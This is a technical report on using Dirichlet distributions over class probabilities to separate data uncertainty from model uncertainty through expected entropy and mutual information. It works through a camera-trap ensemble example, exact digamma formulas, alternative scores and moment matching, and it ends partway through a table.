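# Dirichlet distributions over class probabilities: separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty with expected entropy and mutual information

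## From one softmax vector to a distribution over class probabilities

A neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes usually ends in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Users read these numbers as class probabilities. They show how uncertain the label is, but not how far to trust the probabilities themselves. A second-order distribution represents this further uncertainty as a probability distribution over whole vectors of class probabilities. For classifiers, the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. Researchers compute expected entropy and mutual information from it, and interpret the first as uncertainty in the data and the second as uncertainty of the model.

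### Two inputs with the same average

Suppose a wildlife survey runs camera traps and sorts the pictures into wolf, dog and fox with an ensemble, here ten networks that the survey team trained separately. Input A is a blurred picture from dusk. Input B is sharp, but the animal has a coat that hardly occurs in the training set. The networks output these probabilities for wolf, dog and fox, in that order:

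| Networks | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) |
| 6 to 8 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.25, 0.65, 0.10) |
| 9 and 10 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.25, 0.15, 0.60) |
| Average | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) |

The average vector is exactly the same in both cases, so any function of it takes the same value for the blurred wolf and the strange coat and cannot distinguish them. The same limitation applies to a single network whose softmax output equals that average.

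But the team would want to treat the two pictures differently. On A, the networks agree that about half of such pictures show wolves. If they are right (ten networks can share a mistake), another thousand labelled pictures of the same kind would not change the odds, and only a second photograph or a better camera would help. On B, the networks disagree, and adding a biologist's labels for this picture and a few like it to the training set might resolve this. Until then, it makes sense to set the picture aside.

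The difference does not matter if the team has to name an animal on the spot. A and B would then lead to the same answer, because the expected loss of each guess depends only on the average vector. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) associate this point with Bayesian decision theory and accept it for decisions that an agent cannot avoid. But they argue that agents can often refuse or delay a decision, or work to reduce the uncertainty, as in active learning, where the learner picks which examples people should label next.

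### Entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

A vector μ = (μ1, …, μK) of class probabilities defines a categorical distribution, in which class k has probability μk. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex, which is a triangle for three classes. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one class, and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Every softmax output, or first-order distribution, is one point in the simplex. Input A's ten points coincide, while input B's form three clumps, each closer to a different corner, and the mean of all ten is A's point.

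The standard measure of how undecided a single vector is, its entropy, is

H(μ) = −(μ1 log μ1 + … + μK log μK).

Entropy is zero at a corner of the simplex and reaches its maximum, log K, at the center. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, as Shannon noted in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948: base 2 gives bits, and base e gives natural units, now called nats. One nat is about 1.443 bits. The vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.030 nats, or 1.485 bits, against a maximum of 1.099 nats for three classes. All figures from here on are in nats because the Dirichlet formulas are simplest in natural logarithms. A threshold tuned in bits is too high by a factor of 1.443 when applied to entropies in nats.

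A and B have the same high entropy, 1.030. Hoarau (2026) notes in *Can we trust our models?* that the entropy of a prediction does not distinguish a model that is uncertain because the problem is hard from one that is uncertain because it has had too little training. The first case is usually called data (or aleatoric) uncertainty, the doubt about the label that would remain if the true class probabilities were known. The second is called model (or epistemic) uncertainty, the doubt about those probabilities, which more data could reduce.

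Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same point with two classes by comparing a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaging over the possible biases gives a probability of 1/2 for heads in both cases, so the average doesn't show whether the bias is known. They also ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, a question that involves no chance. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but could settle it with a dictionary.

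The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) list sensor noise, processes with a random component and disagreement between human annotators as sources of data uncertainty. Their example of model uncertainty is a network trained on one cat and a hundred dogs. It fails on many cats, and training on more cat pictures fixes this.

Whether uncertainty counts as data or model uncertainty depends on which measurements are available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. The uncertainty from the overlap is irreducible only if the model is limited to the first measurement. Adding the second can remove it, but a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. The blur in input A is data uncertainty in this sense. It can't be reduced with the photograph alone, though an infrared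 camera might remove it.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, separate out a third kind of uncertainty, distributional uncertainty, which arises when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Below, "model uncertainty" includes distributional uncertainty, as it does in Bayesian treatments.

### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has one positive concentration parameter per class, α1 to αK. Their sum, α0, is the precision. The density at a point μ of the simplex is

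Dir(μ; α) = Γ(α0) / (Γ(α1) · … · Γ(αK)) · μ1^(α1−1) · … · μK^(αK−1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to real numbers. The fraction in front only makes the density integrate to one. Two short formulas do most of the work later on:

mean of μk = αk / α0

variance of μk = μ̄k (1 − μ̄k) / (α0 + 1), where μ̄k is that mean.

The ratios of the parameters therefore determine the mean, and for a given mean, the precision alone determines the spread. Both camera-trap inputs need ratios of 5 : 3 : 2. For B, the parameters (1.5, 0.9, 0.6) have a precision of 3 and give the wolf probability a variance of 0.25/4, which is a standard deviation of 0.25. This matches the spread in the table, where the ten networks give the wolf a probability of either 0.75 or 0.25, with an average of 0.5. For A, the networks agree perfectly, which corresponds to infinite precision. A Dirichlet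 with parameters (50, 30, 20) can represent near agreement, with a precision of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the wolf probability.

We can read the parameters as counts. Suppose the prior belief about μ is Dir(α), and N labels then arrive, Nk of them for class k. Their likelihood is the product of the terms μk^Nk. Multiplying it by the prior density adds the exponents, so each factor becomes μk^(αk+Nk−1). The result is another Dirichlet density, with parameters αk + Nk. Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. Since updating adds the observed counts to the parameters, the parameters act as pseudo-counts, observations that the belief already contains. Someone who starts from (1, 1, 1) and then sees 49 wolves, 29 dogs and 19 foxes arrives at (50, 30, 20). The Dirichlet for B has the weight of only three observations.

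For a classifier, this reading is partly figurative. Nobody collects 97 labels for one photograph, and a network that outputs (50, 30, 20) has not counted anything. Researchers still speak of "evidence" for a class, but whether that evidence reflects real data depends on how the network is trained.

Malinin and Gales describe three shapes that a second-order distribution should take. For a confident prediction, it should be sharp at one corner of the simplex, like Dir(100, 1, 1), whose mean for the first class is 0.98. For an input where the classes overlap, it should be sharp in the middle, like Dir(50, 50, 50). For an input unlike the training data, it should be flat, like Dir(1, 1, 1), whose density is the same everywhere. The last two have the same mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has the maximum entropy of 1.099 nats, so a softmax vector can't distinguish them, just as it couldn't distinguish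 A and B.

Shapes other than the flat one can also represent ignorance. *JUCAL* (2026) reserves the flat shape for inputs with both kinds of uncertainty, and represents model uncertainty alone by spreading mass over several corners. A Dirichlet can do this when its parameters are below one. Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) puts most of its mass close to the corners, which suits a picture whose animal is perfectly identifiable, but not by this model. The Dirichlet for B is between these two shapes. Its parameters for dog and fox are below one, so its density rises towards the edges of the triangle where one of those two classes has zero probability.

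### Where second-order distributions come from

The oldest way to get a distribution over class probabilities is Bayesian. It uses a posterior distribution over all settings of the network's weights rather than a single setting, based on the prior and how well each setting fits the training data. Each setting maps a given input to one point on the simplex, so the distribution over weights induces a distribution over points. The exact posterior is intractable for neural networks, so practitioners sample from approximations. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the same network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. An ensemble like the survey team's is a cruder method that trains several networks and treats their outputs as the sample.

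The remaining approach is to train a single network to output the parameters of the distribution in one pass, as Prior Networks and evidential networks do with a Dirichlet. *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) calls such methods explicit and the Bayesian and ensemble methods implicit. In practice, implicit methods take more computation because they typically need many passes for each input.

The routes can give different distributions for the same input. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, trained an ensemble of 50 networks, a dropout model and a Dirichlet network on petal measurements from three species of iris. At a test point in an empty region, roughly equally far from all three species, the Dirichlet network spread its density almost evenly over the simplex. The ensemble and the dropout model still favoured two of the species, though with more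 scatter than elsewhere. At another point, in a gap between two species, the ensemble and the dropout model slightly favoured one of the pair, while the Dirichlet network concentrated its density on the other. Two points from a toy data set cannot show which method is better, but they show that the spread on the simplex depends partly on the method.

The Dirichlet is used mainly because it is convenient. Yoon and Kim want a family of second-order distributions to have a finite set of parameters with closed-form summaries, and to be flexible enough for the patterns of uncertainty that occur in practice. They attribute the Dirichlet's popularity to the first property and describe later work that tries to improve on the second. Their own model mixes several Dirichlets, one for each class, mainly to make it easier to interpret how the uncertainty arises. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026)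 argues that the distributions deep networks actually produce are rarely Dirichlet-shaped. Input B is an example. Its ten predictions form three clumps, whereas Dir(1.5, 0.9, 0.6) has the same mean and variances but no clumps.

### Why softmax training leaves the precision open

It may seem that an ordinary classifier already contains a Dirichlet. Call the raw scores z1 to zK and set αk = exp(zk). The parameters are then positive, as they must be, and the mean of the Dirichlet is

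αk / α0 = exp(zk) / (exp(z1) + … + exp(zK)),

which is the softmax formula. Malinin and Gales draw the consequence that a standard softmax network can pass for a Dirichlet network of which users see only the mean.

However, the precision in such a network carries no information. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. That probability is αk/α0. Adding a constant c to every raw score multiplies all the parameters by exp(c), which leaves the ratio unchanged. For example, A's Dir(50, 30, 20) and B's Dir(1.5, 0.9, 0.6) differ by a shift of 3.51 in every score, but if the animal is a wolf, both incur a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693. Since the loss doesn't distinguish A's near certainty about the odds from B's near ignorance, the sum of the exponentiated scores depends on the starting weights and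 the optimiser. Making the precision informative requires a different training objective.

### Origins

Gupta and Richards, in *The history of the Dirichlet and Liouville distributions*, begin with integral formulas by Dirichlet and Liouville. Such a distribution was used to express ignorance before it had its name. Zabell (1984), in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, recounts that Laplace proposed a flat prior for several categories in 1778. With t categories and N observations, n of them in a given category, this prior gives that category a probability of (n + 1)/(N + t) on the next draw, which is the pseudo-count rule with every parameter starting at one. The Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson found a deeper justification, published posthumously in 1932. He showed that, with three or more categories and leaving degenerate cases aside, the prior must be a Dirichlet if the order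 of the observations is irrelevant and the probability that the next one falls in a category depends only on the total number of observations and the number in that category. Philosophers and statisticians largely overlooked the result until I. J. Good took it up in a 1965 monograph. By 1973, *Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems* treated the Dirichlet's role as a conjugate prior as common knowledge. For neural networks, Denker and LeCun (1990), in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, showed how to compute the mean and spread of the outputs that are consistent with an input and the training data. Networks that output a Dirichlet themselves followed in 2018.

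This report first splits the 1.030 nats into data uncertainty and model uncertainty, for A and for B. It then explains how to fit a Dirichlet to an ensemble's predictions and how to train one network to output it. The later questions are harder. They include whether a learned precision reflects a lack of knowledge at all, what the two numbers leave out, which tasks each one suits, and how reliable they are when someone deliberately alters the input.

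## Computing expected entropy and mutual information

For both camera-trap pictures, the entropy of the average vector is 1.030 nats, which is the total uncertainty about the label. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual vectors, and subtracting it from the total gives the mutual information. The calculation needs only averages and logarithms for an ensemble, and there is an exact formula for a Dirichlet distribution.

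### Why the total splits in two

Let μ be a random vector from the second-order distribution, and let μ̄ be the mean of all such vectors. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far μ lies from μ̄:

KL(μ ‖ μ̄) = μ1 log(μ1/μ̄1) + … + μK log(μK/μ̄K).

It is zero if the two vectors coincide and positive otherwise. Writing each logarithm as a difference gives

KL(μ ‖ μ̄) = −H(μ) − (μ1 log μ̄1 + … + μK log μ̄K).

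Now average both sides over μ. The first term on the right becomes minus the expected entropy. In the bracket, the logarithms are constants and each μk averages to μ̄k, so the second term, with its minus sign, becomes H(μ̄). The result is

E[KL(μ ‖ μ̄)] = H(μ̄) − E[H(μ)],

which says that the total uncertainty equals the expected entropy plus the mean divergence of the vectors from their average.

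This mean divergence is the mutual information between the label and μ, which by definition compares the label's distribution when μ is known (μ itself) with its distribution when μ is unknown (μ̄). It measures how much knowing the true class probabilities would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much a single label would reveal about μ. Since KL divergence is never negative, the expected entropy can't exceed the total.

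Information theorists call this mutual information the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) derives it both as a difference of entropies and as a mean KL divergence. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls it diversity and uses it to measure how much the members of an ensemble disagree.

### From choosing labels to splitting uncertainty

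Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the identity to decide which inputs people should label next. They wanted the input whose label was expected to most reduce the entropy of the posterior distribution over the model's parameters. Computing the expected reduction directly is hard because the model may have many parameters and the posterior needs a separate update for every candidate input and every label it might receive. Because mutual information is symmetric, the expected reduction equals H(μ̄) − E[H(μ)], which requires only entropies over the classes, computed with the current posterior.

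They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It selects inputs for which the average prediction is uncertain but the individual parameter settings give confident predictions. One of their artificial data sets had a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. An older method, which selects inputs by total uncertainty alone, performed poorly there because it doesn't account for label noise. That method would also rank the blurred wolf and the strange coat equally.

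In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) interpreted expected entropy as data uncertainty and mutual information as model uncertainty, as is now usual. They worked on regression, where the network predicts a number. In one toy problem, the noise varied with the input and most of the training points lay in three clusters. Mutual information was high in the sparse regions between the clusters, while total uncertainty did not distinguish those regions. But in a simulated system called wet-chicken, mutual information peaked in a corner where the dynamics were hard to learn, rather than in the corner with the fewest data.

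The split is still used, but its interpretation depends on the model. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that mutual information meaningfully measures model uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. If all members of an ensemble share a wrong assumption, they can agree on the same wrong class probabilities, which makes their mutual information close to zero. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects more generally that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance, an objection discussed in a later section.

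### The split for two pictures

With M networks, the formulas are

total uncertainty = H(μ̄), where μ̄ = (μ(1) + … + μ(M)) / M

expected entropy = (H(μ(1)) + … + H(μ(M))) / M

mutual information = total uncertainty − expected entropy.

These averages give each network the same weight. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) allows unequal weights, proportional to how well each member explains the training data. The identity still holds as long as both averages use the same weights.

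The ten networks in the first table agreed and disagreed more neatly than real networks do, so the examples from here on use an ensemble of five with the same averages. The columns H and KL give each network's entropy and its divergence from the average, in nats.

| Network | Input A | H | KL | Input B | H | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 1.030 | 0.000 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.394 | 0.370 |
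| 2 | (0.54, 0.28, 0.18) | 0.998 | 0.003 | (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) | 0.898 | 0.377 |
| 3 | (0.46, 0.32, 0.22) | 1.055 | 0.003 | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.639 | 0.197 |
| 4 | (0.52, 0.27, 0.21) | 1.021 | 0.002 | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 1.030 | 0.194 |
| 5 | (0.48, 0.33, 0.19) | 1.034 | 0.002 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.040 | 0.010 |
| Average | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 1.027 | 0.002 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.800 | 0.230 |

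For A, expected entropy accounts for 1.027 of the 1.030 nats, and mutual information is about 0.002. For B, expected entropy is 0.800 and mutual information is 0.230. B's mutual information is about a hundred times A's, so BALD would send B to the biologist first.

So most of the total uncertainty counts as data uncertainty, even for B. The networks disagree, but most of them are also individually unsure, and expected entropy averages the uncertainty in their predictions whether or not the data justify it.

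The two ways of computing mutual information give the same average over networks, but their values for a single network can differ. On input B, network 4 outputs the same three probabilities as the average vector, but in a different order, and ranks dog first. Its entropy therefore equals the total entropy, so the difference is zero, but its divergence from the average is 0.194.

### How disagreement turns into nats

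For vectors close to their average, a second-order Taylor expansion of the KL divergence gives a useful approximation:

mutual information ≈ ½ × (var(μ1)/μ̄1 + … + var(μK)/μ̄K).

For A, the variances of the three classes are 0.0008, 0.00052 and 0.0002, and the formula gives the exact value of 0.0022. For B, where the networks' predictions are far apart, it gives 0.206 instead of the exact 0.230.

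Because of the division by μ̄k, the same spread adds more to mutual information when the class's average probability is low. Suppose there are two classes, and the networks' probabilities for the first have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Mutual information is about 0.0002 nats if the average probability is 0.5, and about 0.0026 nats, nearly thirteen times as much, if the average is 0.02.

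In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) prove a version of this formula for large training sets, assuming, among other things, that some setting of the parameters yields the true class probabilities. Mutual information then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. They find the dependence on μ̄k sensible because more data could remove much uncertainty when the prediction is uncertain but the true outcome is nearly certain.

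Jain and Bates also apply the split twice to find out where an ensemble's disagreement comes from. They randomly reweight the training examples many times and train several networks on each reweighted set, using different random seeds. The mutual information then splits into disagreement between seeds within a set and disagreement between sets. An ordinary deep ensemble trains every member on the same data, so it estimates only the part due to the seeds. That part was the larger one in their experiments, which may explain why such ensembles work well despite leaving out the other.

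### The exact formula for a Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution describes infinitely many vectors, so averaging their entropies means solving an integral. This needs one more function, the digamma function ψ, which is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For a whole number n,

ψ(n + 1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − γ,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the nth harmonic number, Hn (with a subscript-like n, unlike the entropy H(μ)).

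The derivation has three steps:

1. The integral of μ1^(α1−1) · … · μK^(αK−1) over the simplex is Γ(α1) · … · Γ(αK) / Γ(α0), because the Dirichlet density integrates to one. Taking the logarithm of both sides and differentiating with respect to αk gives E[ln μk] = ψ(αk) − ψ(α0).
2. Expected entropy involves E[μk ln μk]. Multiplying the density by μk raises one exponent by one, which produces another Dirichlet density, with αk + 1 in place of αk, times the factor αk/α0. Therefore E[μk ln μk] = (αk/α0) × (ψ(αk + 1) − ψ(α0 + 1)).
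3. Summing over the classes and changing the sign gives the result, where μ̄k = αk/α0:

expected entropy = ψ(α0 + 1) − (μ̄1 ψ(α1 + 1) + … + μ̄K ψ(αK + 1)).

Mutual information is again H(μ̄) minus the expected entropy. If all the parameters are whole numbers, γ cancels and the calculation can be done by hand. For Dir(5, 3, 2), expected entropy is H10 − (0.5 H5 + 0.3 H3 + 0.2 H2) = 2.929 − 1.992 = 0.937 nats. The mean is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), as for the two pictures, so mutual information is 1.030 − 0.937 ≈ 0.092 nats, calculated from the unrounded values.

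The formula for expected entropy predates neural networks that output a Dirichlet. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) credits it to Wolpert and Wolf in 1995. Malinin and Gales derived it for Prior Networks in 2018, and *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Tsiligkaridis, 2019) uses the same expression. *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Woo, 2022) nevertheless states that no analytic formula was known, and derives a longer one. The two are equivalent, and for Dir(1, 1) both give a mutual information of 0.193.

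Rearranging the terms makes the behaviour of mutual information easier to see. With g(x) = ψ(x + 1) − ln x,

mutual information = μ̄1 g(α1) + … + μ̄K g(αK) − g(α0).

The function g is positive, falls as x grows and is close to 1/(2x) for large x. Substituting 1/(2x) gives (K − 1)/(2α0). The variance approximation gives almost the same expression, which is more accurate at low precision in the examples with this mean:

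mutual information ≈ (K − 1) / (2(α0 + 1)).

For Dir(50, 30, 20), the approximation gives 0.0099, which is correct to four decimals. For Dir(5, 3, 2), it gives 0.091 instead of the exact 0.092, and for Dir(1.5, 0.9, 0.6), 0.250 instead of 0.257. A high precision doesn't guarantee accuracy, because every parameter has to be large. Dir(100, 1, 1) has a precision of 102, but the approximation gives 0.0097 instead of 0.0083. With ten parameters of 0.1 each, it gives 2.25 instead of 1.46.

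### Why a flat Dirichlet scores so low

Since the flat Dirichlet stands for ignorance of the class probabilities, one might expect its mutual information to be close to the maximum, ln K. But its expected entropy is HK − 1, where HK is the Kth harmonic number, and its mutual information is therefore

ln K − (HK − 1).

| Classes | Total uncertainty (ln K) | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Mutual information as share of total |
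|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 28% |
| 3 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | 24% |
| 10 | 2.303 | 1.929 | 0.374 | 16% |
| 100 | 4.605 | 4.187 | 0.418 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 6.485 | 0.422 | 6% |

For a flat Dirichlet, mutual information increases with the number of classes toward a limit of 1 − γ, or about 0.423 nats. With a thousand classes, 94% of the total uncertainty counts as data uncertainty, even though the flat Dirichlet is meant to express complete ignorance.

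This happens because, with many classes, few vectors in the simplex are close to a corner, so a flat distribution produces mostly vectors that spread their probability widely. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek describe the same effect in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, which deals with estimating entropies from small samples. They found that for a Dirichlet with equal parameters and many classes, the choice of parameter fixes the entropy almost completely. A flat prior on the vectors therefore strongly constrains their entropy. For the flat Dirichlet over a thousand classes, the entropies of random vectors have a mean of 6.485 nats and a standard deviation of only 0.017.

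The limit applies to more than the flat case. If every parameter is at least one, each g(αk) in the rearranged formula is at most g(1) = 1 − γ, and the formula then subtracts a positive number. Mutual information therefore stays below 0.423, whatever the number of classes. Evidential networks commonly add one to a non-negative output to obtain each parameter, and training cannot raise the mutual information of networks that do this above the limit.

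Mutual information approaches ln K only if the probability vectors lie close to the corners of the simplex and are spread equally among them, as happens when the parameters are small and equal. For Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1), it is 0.844 nats, out of a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.099. Woo's plots for two classes show the same pattern, with mutual information rising as the parameters shrink and expected entropy rising as they grow.

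Dividing by ln K doesn't solve the problem. The last column of the table shows mutual information divided by ln K, and the value for the flat Dirichlet still drops from 28% to 6% as the number of classes grows. It is more informative to compare an input's mutual information with that of the flat Dirichlet over the same number of classes. Input B, at 0.230, has 87% of the mutual information of a flat Dirichlet over three classes, but only 21% of the theoretical maximum. A threshold tuned on ten classes needs retuning for a thousand.

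### Other scores for the spread

Researchers also use several other scores for model uncertainty. The simplest is the precision α0 itself, with low values indicating high uncertainty. Vacuity turns it around:

vacuity = K / α0.

Vacuity comes from subjective logic, which extends probability to represent ignorance explicitly. In evidential networks, as Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) describe in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, the evidence for a class is αk − 1, its belief mass is this evidence divided by α0, and the vacuity is the remaining mass. For example, Dir(50, 30, 20) has belief masses of 0.49, 0.29 and 0.19 and a vacuity of 0.03, which add up to one. The scale from 0 to 1 depends on the convention that each class starts with a parameter of one. Chen and colleagues argue for making this starting amount adjustable, which changes the vacuity for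 the same evidence.

Total variance is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. For a Dirichlet, it is

total variance = (1 − μ̄1² − … − μ̄K²) / (α0 + 1).

Despite its name, total variance measures only the spread between vectors, so it is an alternative to mutual information, not to total uncertainty. It comes from a second decomposition, which Depeweg and colleagues describe for regression, with variance in place of entropy. By the law of total variance, the variance of the outcome equals the variance of its conditional mean plus the average of its conditional variance. For classes, one can apply this to a 0-or-1 variable for each class and add up the results. The summed outcome variance is then 0.62 for each of A and B. The spread between the networks contributes 0.0015 of this for A and 0.158 for B, again a ratio of about one to a hundred. Unlike mutual information, total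 variance does not give extra weight to rare classes.

Differential entropy is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself, rather than of the label:

differential entropy = ln Γ(α1) + … + ln Γ(αK) − ln Γ(α0) + (α0 − K) ψ(α0) − ((α1 − 1) ψ(α1) + … + (αK − 1) ψ(αK)).

The differential entropy of a Dirichlet is highest when the distribution is flat, and Malinin and Gales recommend it for recognising inputs unlike the training data. Its values are hard to interpret on their own because even the maximum is negative for three or more classes (−0.69 for three and −12.8 for ten). Computing it for the five points of an ensemble also requires fitting a density to them first.

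The table compares the scores on five Dirichlet distributions over three classes:

| Parameters | Vacuity | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Total variance | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 30, 20) | 0.03 | 1.020 | 0.010 | 0.006 | −3.54 |
| (5, 3, 2) | 0.30 | 0.937 | 0.092 | 0.056 | −1.46 |
| (1.5, 0.9, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.772 | 0.257 | 0.155 | −1.06 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.833 | 0.265 | 0.167 | −0.69 |
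| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 10.00 | 0.255 | 0.844 | 0.513 | −13.02 |

In the first four rows, all the scores for model uncertainty rise together, apart from a tie in vacuity. In the last row, the vectors are concentrated near the corners of the simplex. Mutual information and total variance rank this case as the most uncertain because the vectors favor different classes, while differential entropy ranks it as by far the most certain because the density is concentrated on a small part of the simplex. Vacuity is ten, outside its intended scale, because such small parameters imply negative evidence, which subjective logic doesn't allow.

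Replacing one score with another may reverse the ranking if the parameters can fall below one, so anyone doing this should first check whether they can.

### Errors in practice

A common mistake is to mix logarithm bases. Shaker and Hüllermeier write their formulas with base 2, which gives bits, while the digamma formula gives nats. If a program subtracts A's expected entropy in nats (1.027) from its total uncertainty in bits (1.485), it gets 0.458, about twice the correct mutual information of B. A, the picture on which the networks agree, would then appear to have the most model uncertainty. The opposite mix gives a negative number for A, which is easy to notice.

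Negative values can also come from rounding, because mutual information is often a small difference between two larger numbers. For example, subtracting the rounded figures for A, 1.030 and 1.027, gives 0.003, although the true value is closer to 0.002. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so the subtraction gives a very imprecise value for A's mutual information. Higher precision helps, as does averaging the KL divergences directly, which avoids the subtraction. For a Dirichlet with very large parameters, the approximation (K − 1)/(2(α0 + 1)) is safer than the exact formula. Tiny negative results can be set to zero, but a clearly negative one indicates a mistake in the code.

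One such mistake is to average the networks' raw scores instead of their probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and two networks give the first class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50. Averaging their raw scores and then applying softmax gives that class a probability of 0.91, and the resulting distribution has an entropy of 0.306 nats. The average entropy of the two predictions is 0.375 nats, so the supposed mutual information is −0.069 nats. The identity requires the entropy of the average probabilities, which are 0.745 and 0.255.

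The size of the ensemble sets another limit on mutual information. In an ensemble of M equally weighted networks, mutual information also measures how much information the label gives about which network produced it. Since there are only M networks, this can't exceed ln M. *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) notes that the limit for two distributions is one bit, or 0.693 nats. For five networks, it is 1.609 nats. This has no effect with three classes, where the number of classes already limits mutual information to ln 3 = 1.099. With a thousand classes, that limit rises to 6.908, but five networks that are each certain of a different class reach only 1.609.

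Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information when it is well below this ceiling. Suppose the five networks are a random sample of all the networks that the same training procedure could produce. Their average entropy is then an unbiased estimate of the expected entropy. But their average vector is computed from these same five networks, so they lie closer to it than to the population mean. The entropy of their average is therefore too low in expectation, and so is the mutual information. Nemenman and colleagues point out a related bias in entropies computed from observed frequencies.

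The variance of M values around their own average is, on average, (M − 1)/M of the true variance, so under the variance approximation, estimated mutual information is also about (M − 1)/M of its true value on average. Five networks underestimate it by about a fifth, and a single network gives zero. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) gives a rough correction, which raises mutual information from 0.0022 to 0.0027 for picture A and from 0.230 to 0.287 for picture B, without changing their ranking. But if the survey team replaced its five networks with fifty from the same procedure, uncorrected mutual information would rise by roughly a fifth on average, even though the networks' predictions would be no less certain.

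## Fitting a Dirichlet to an ensemble by matching moments

The exact formulas for expected entropy and mutual information apply to a Dirichlet distribution, but an ensemble produces only a few points in the simplex. Moment matching fits a Dirichlet to these points by matching their mean and variances. It can always match the mean exactly, but usually not all the variances, because each class has its own variance and only the Dirichlet's precision can be adjusted once the mean is fixed.

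### The procedure

For one input and M networks, the steps are:

1. Compute the mean μ̄k and the variance σk² of each class's probability over the networks. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M makes the variance unbiased.
2. Turn each variance into an estimate of the precision. Solving the Dirichlet variance formula for the precision gives μ̄k(1 − μ̄k)/σk² − 1.
3. Combine the class estimates into one precision, α0.
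4. Set αk = μ̄k α0.

Minka (2000), in *Estimating a Dirichlet distribution*, points out that any one class is enough to estimate the precision. With the five networks of the camera-trap example, however, each class gives a different answer:

| Input | | Wolf | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Variance | 0.00100 | 0.00065 | 0.00025 |
| A | Precision estimate | 249 | 322 | 639 |
| B | Variance | 0.125 | 0.059 | 0.014 |
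| B | Precision estimate | 1.0 | 2.6 | 10.6 |

This doesn't happen with two classes, because two probabilities that add up to one have the same variance. *Fast MLE Computation for the Dirichlet Multinomial* (2014) traces moment matching for the two-class case to Dishon and Weiss in 1980. *Structured DropConnect for Uncertainty Inference in Image Classification* (2021) matches a Dirichlet to the mean and variance of a neural network's sampled outputs.

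### Combining the class estimates

The simplest rule is to average the class estimates, as Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, do after dropping any that are infinite, zero or negative. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, pool the variances first:

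α0 = (1 − μ̄1² − … − μ̄K²) / (σ1² + … + σK²) − 1.

The fitted Dirichlet then has the same total variance as the ensemble. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) uses the geometric mean of the class estimates, which lies in between. Minka gives an older version, by Ronning (1989), that averages the logarithms of the estimates over every class but the last, so its result depends on the order of the classes. For B, the result is 1.6 if fox comes last, 3.3 if dog does and 5.2 if wolf does.

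| Rule | Precision, A | Mutual information, A | Precision, B | Mutual information, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of class estimates | 403 | 0.0025 | 4.7 | 0.18 |
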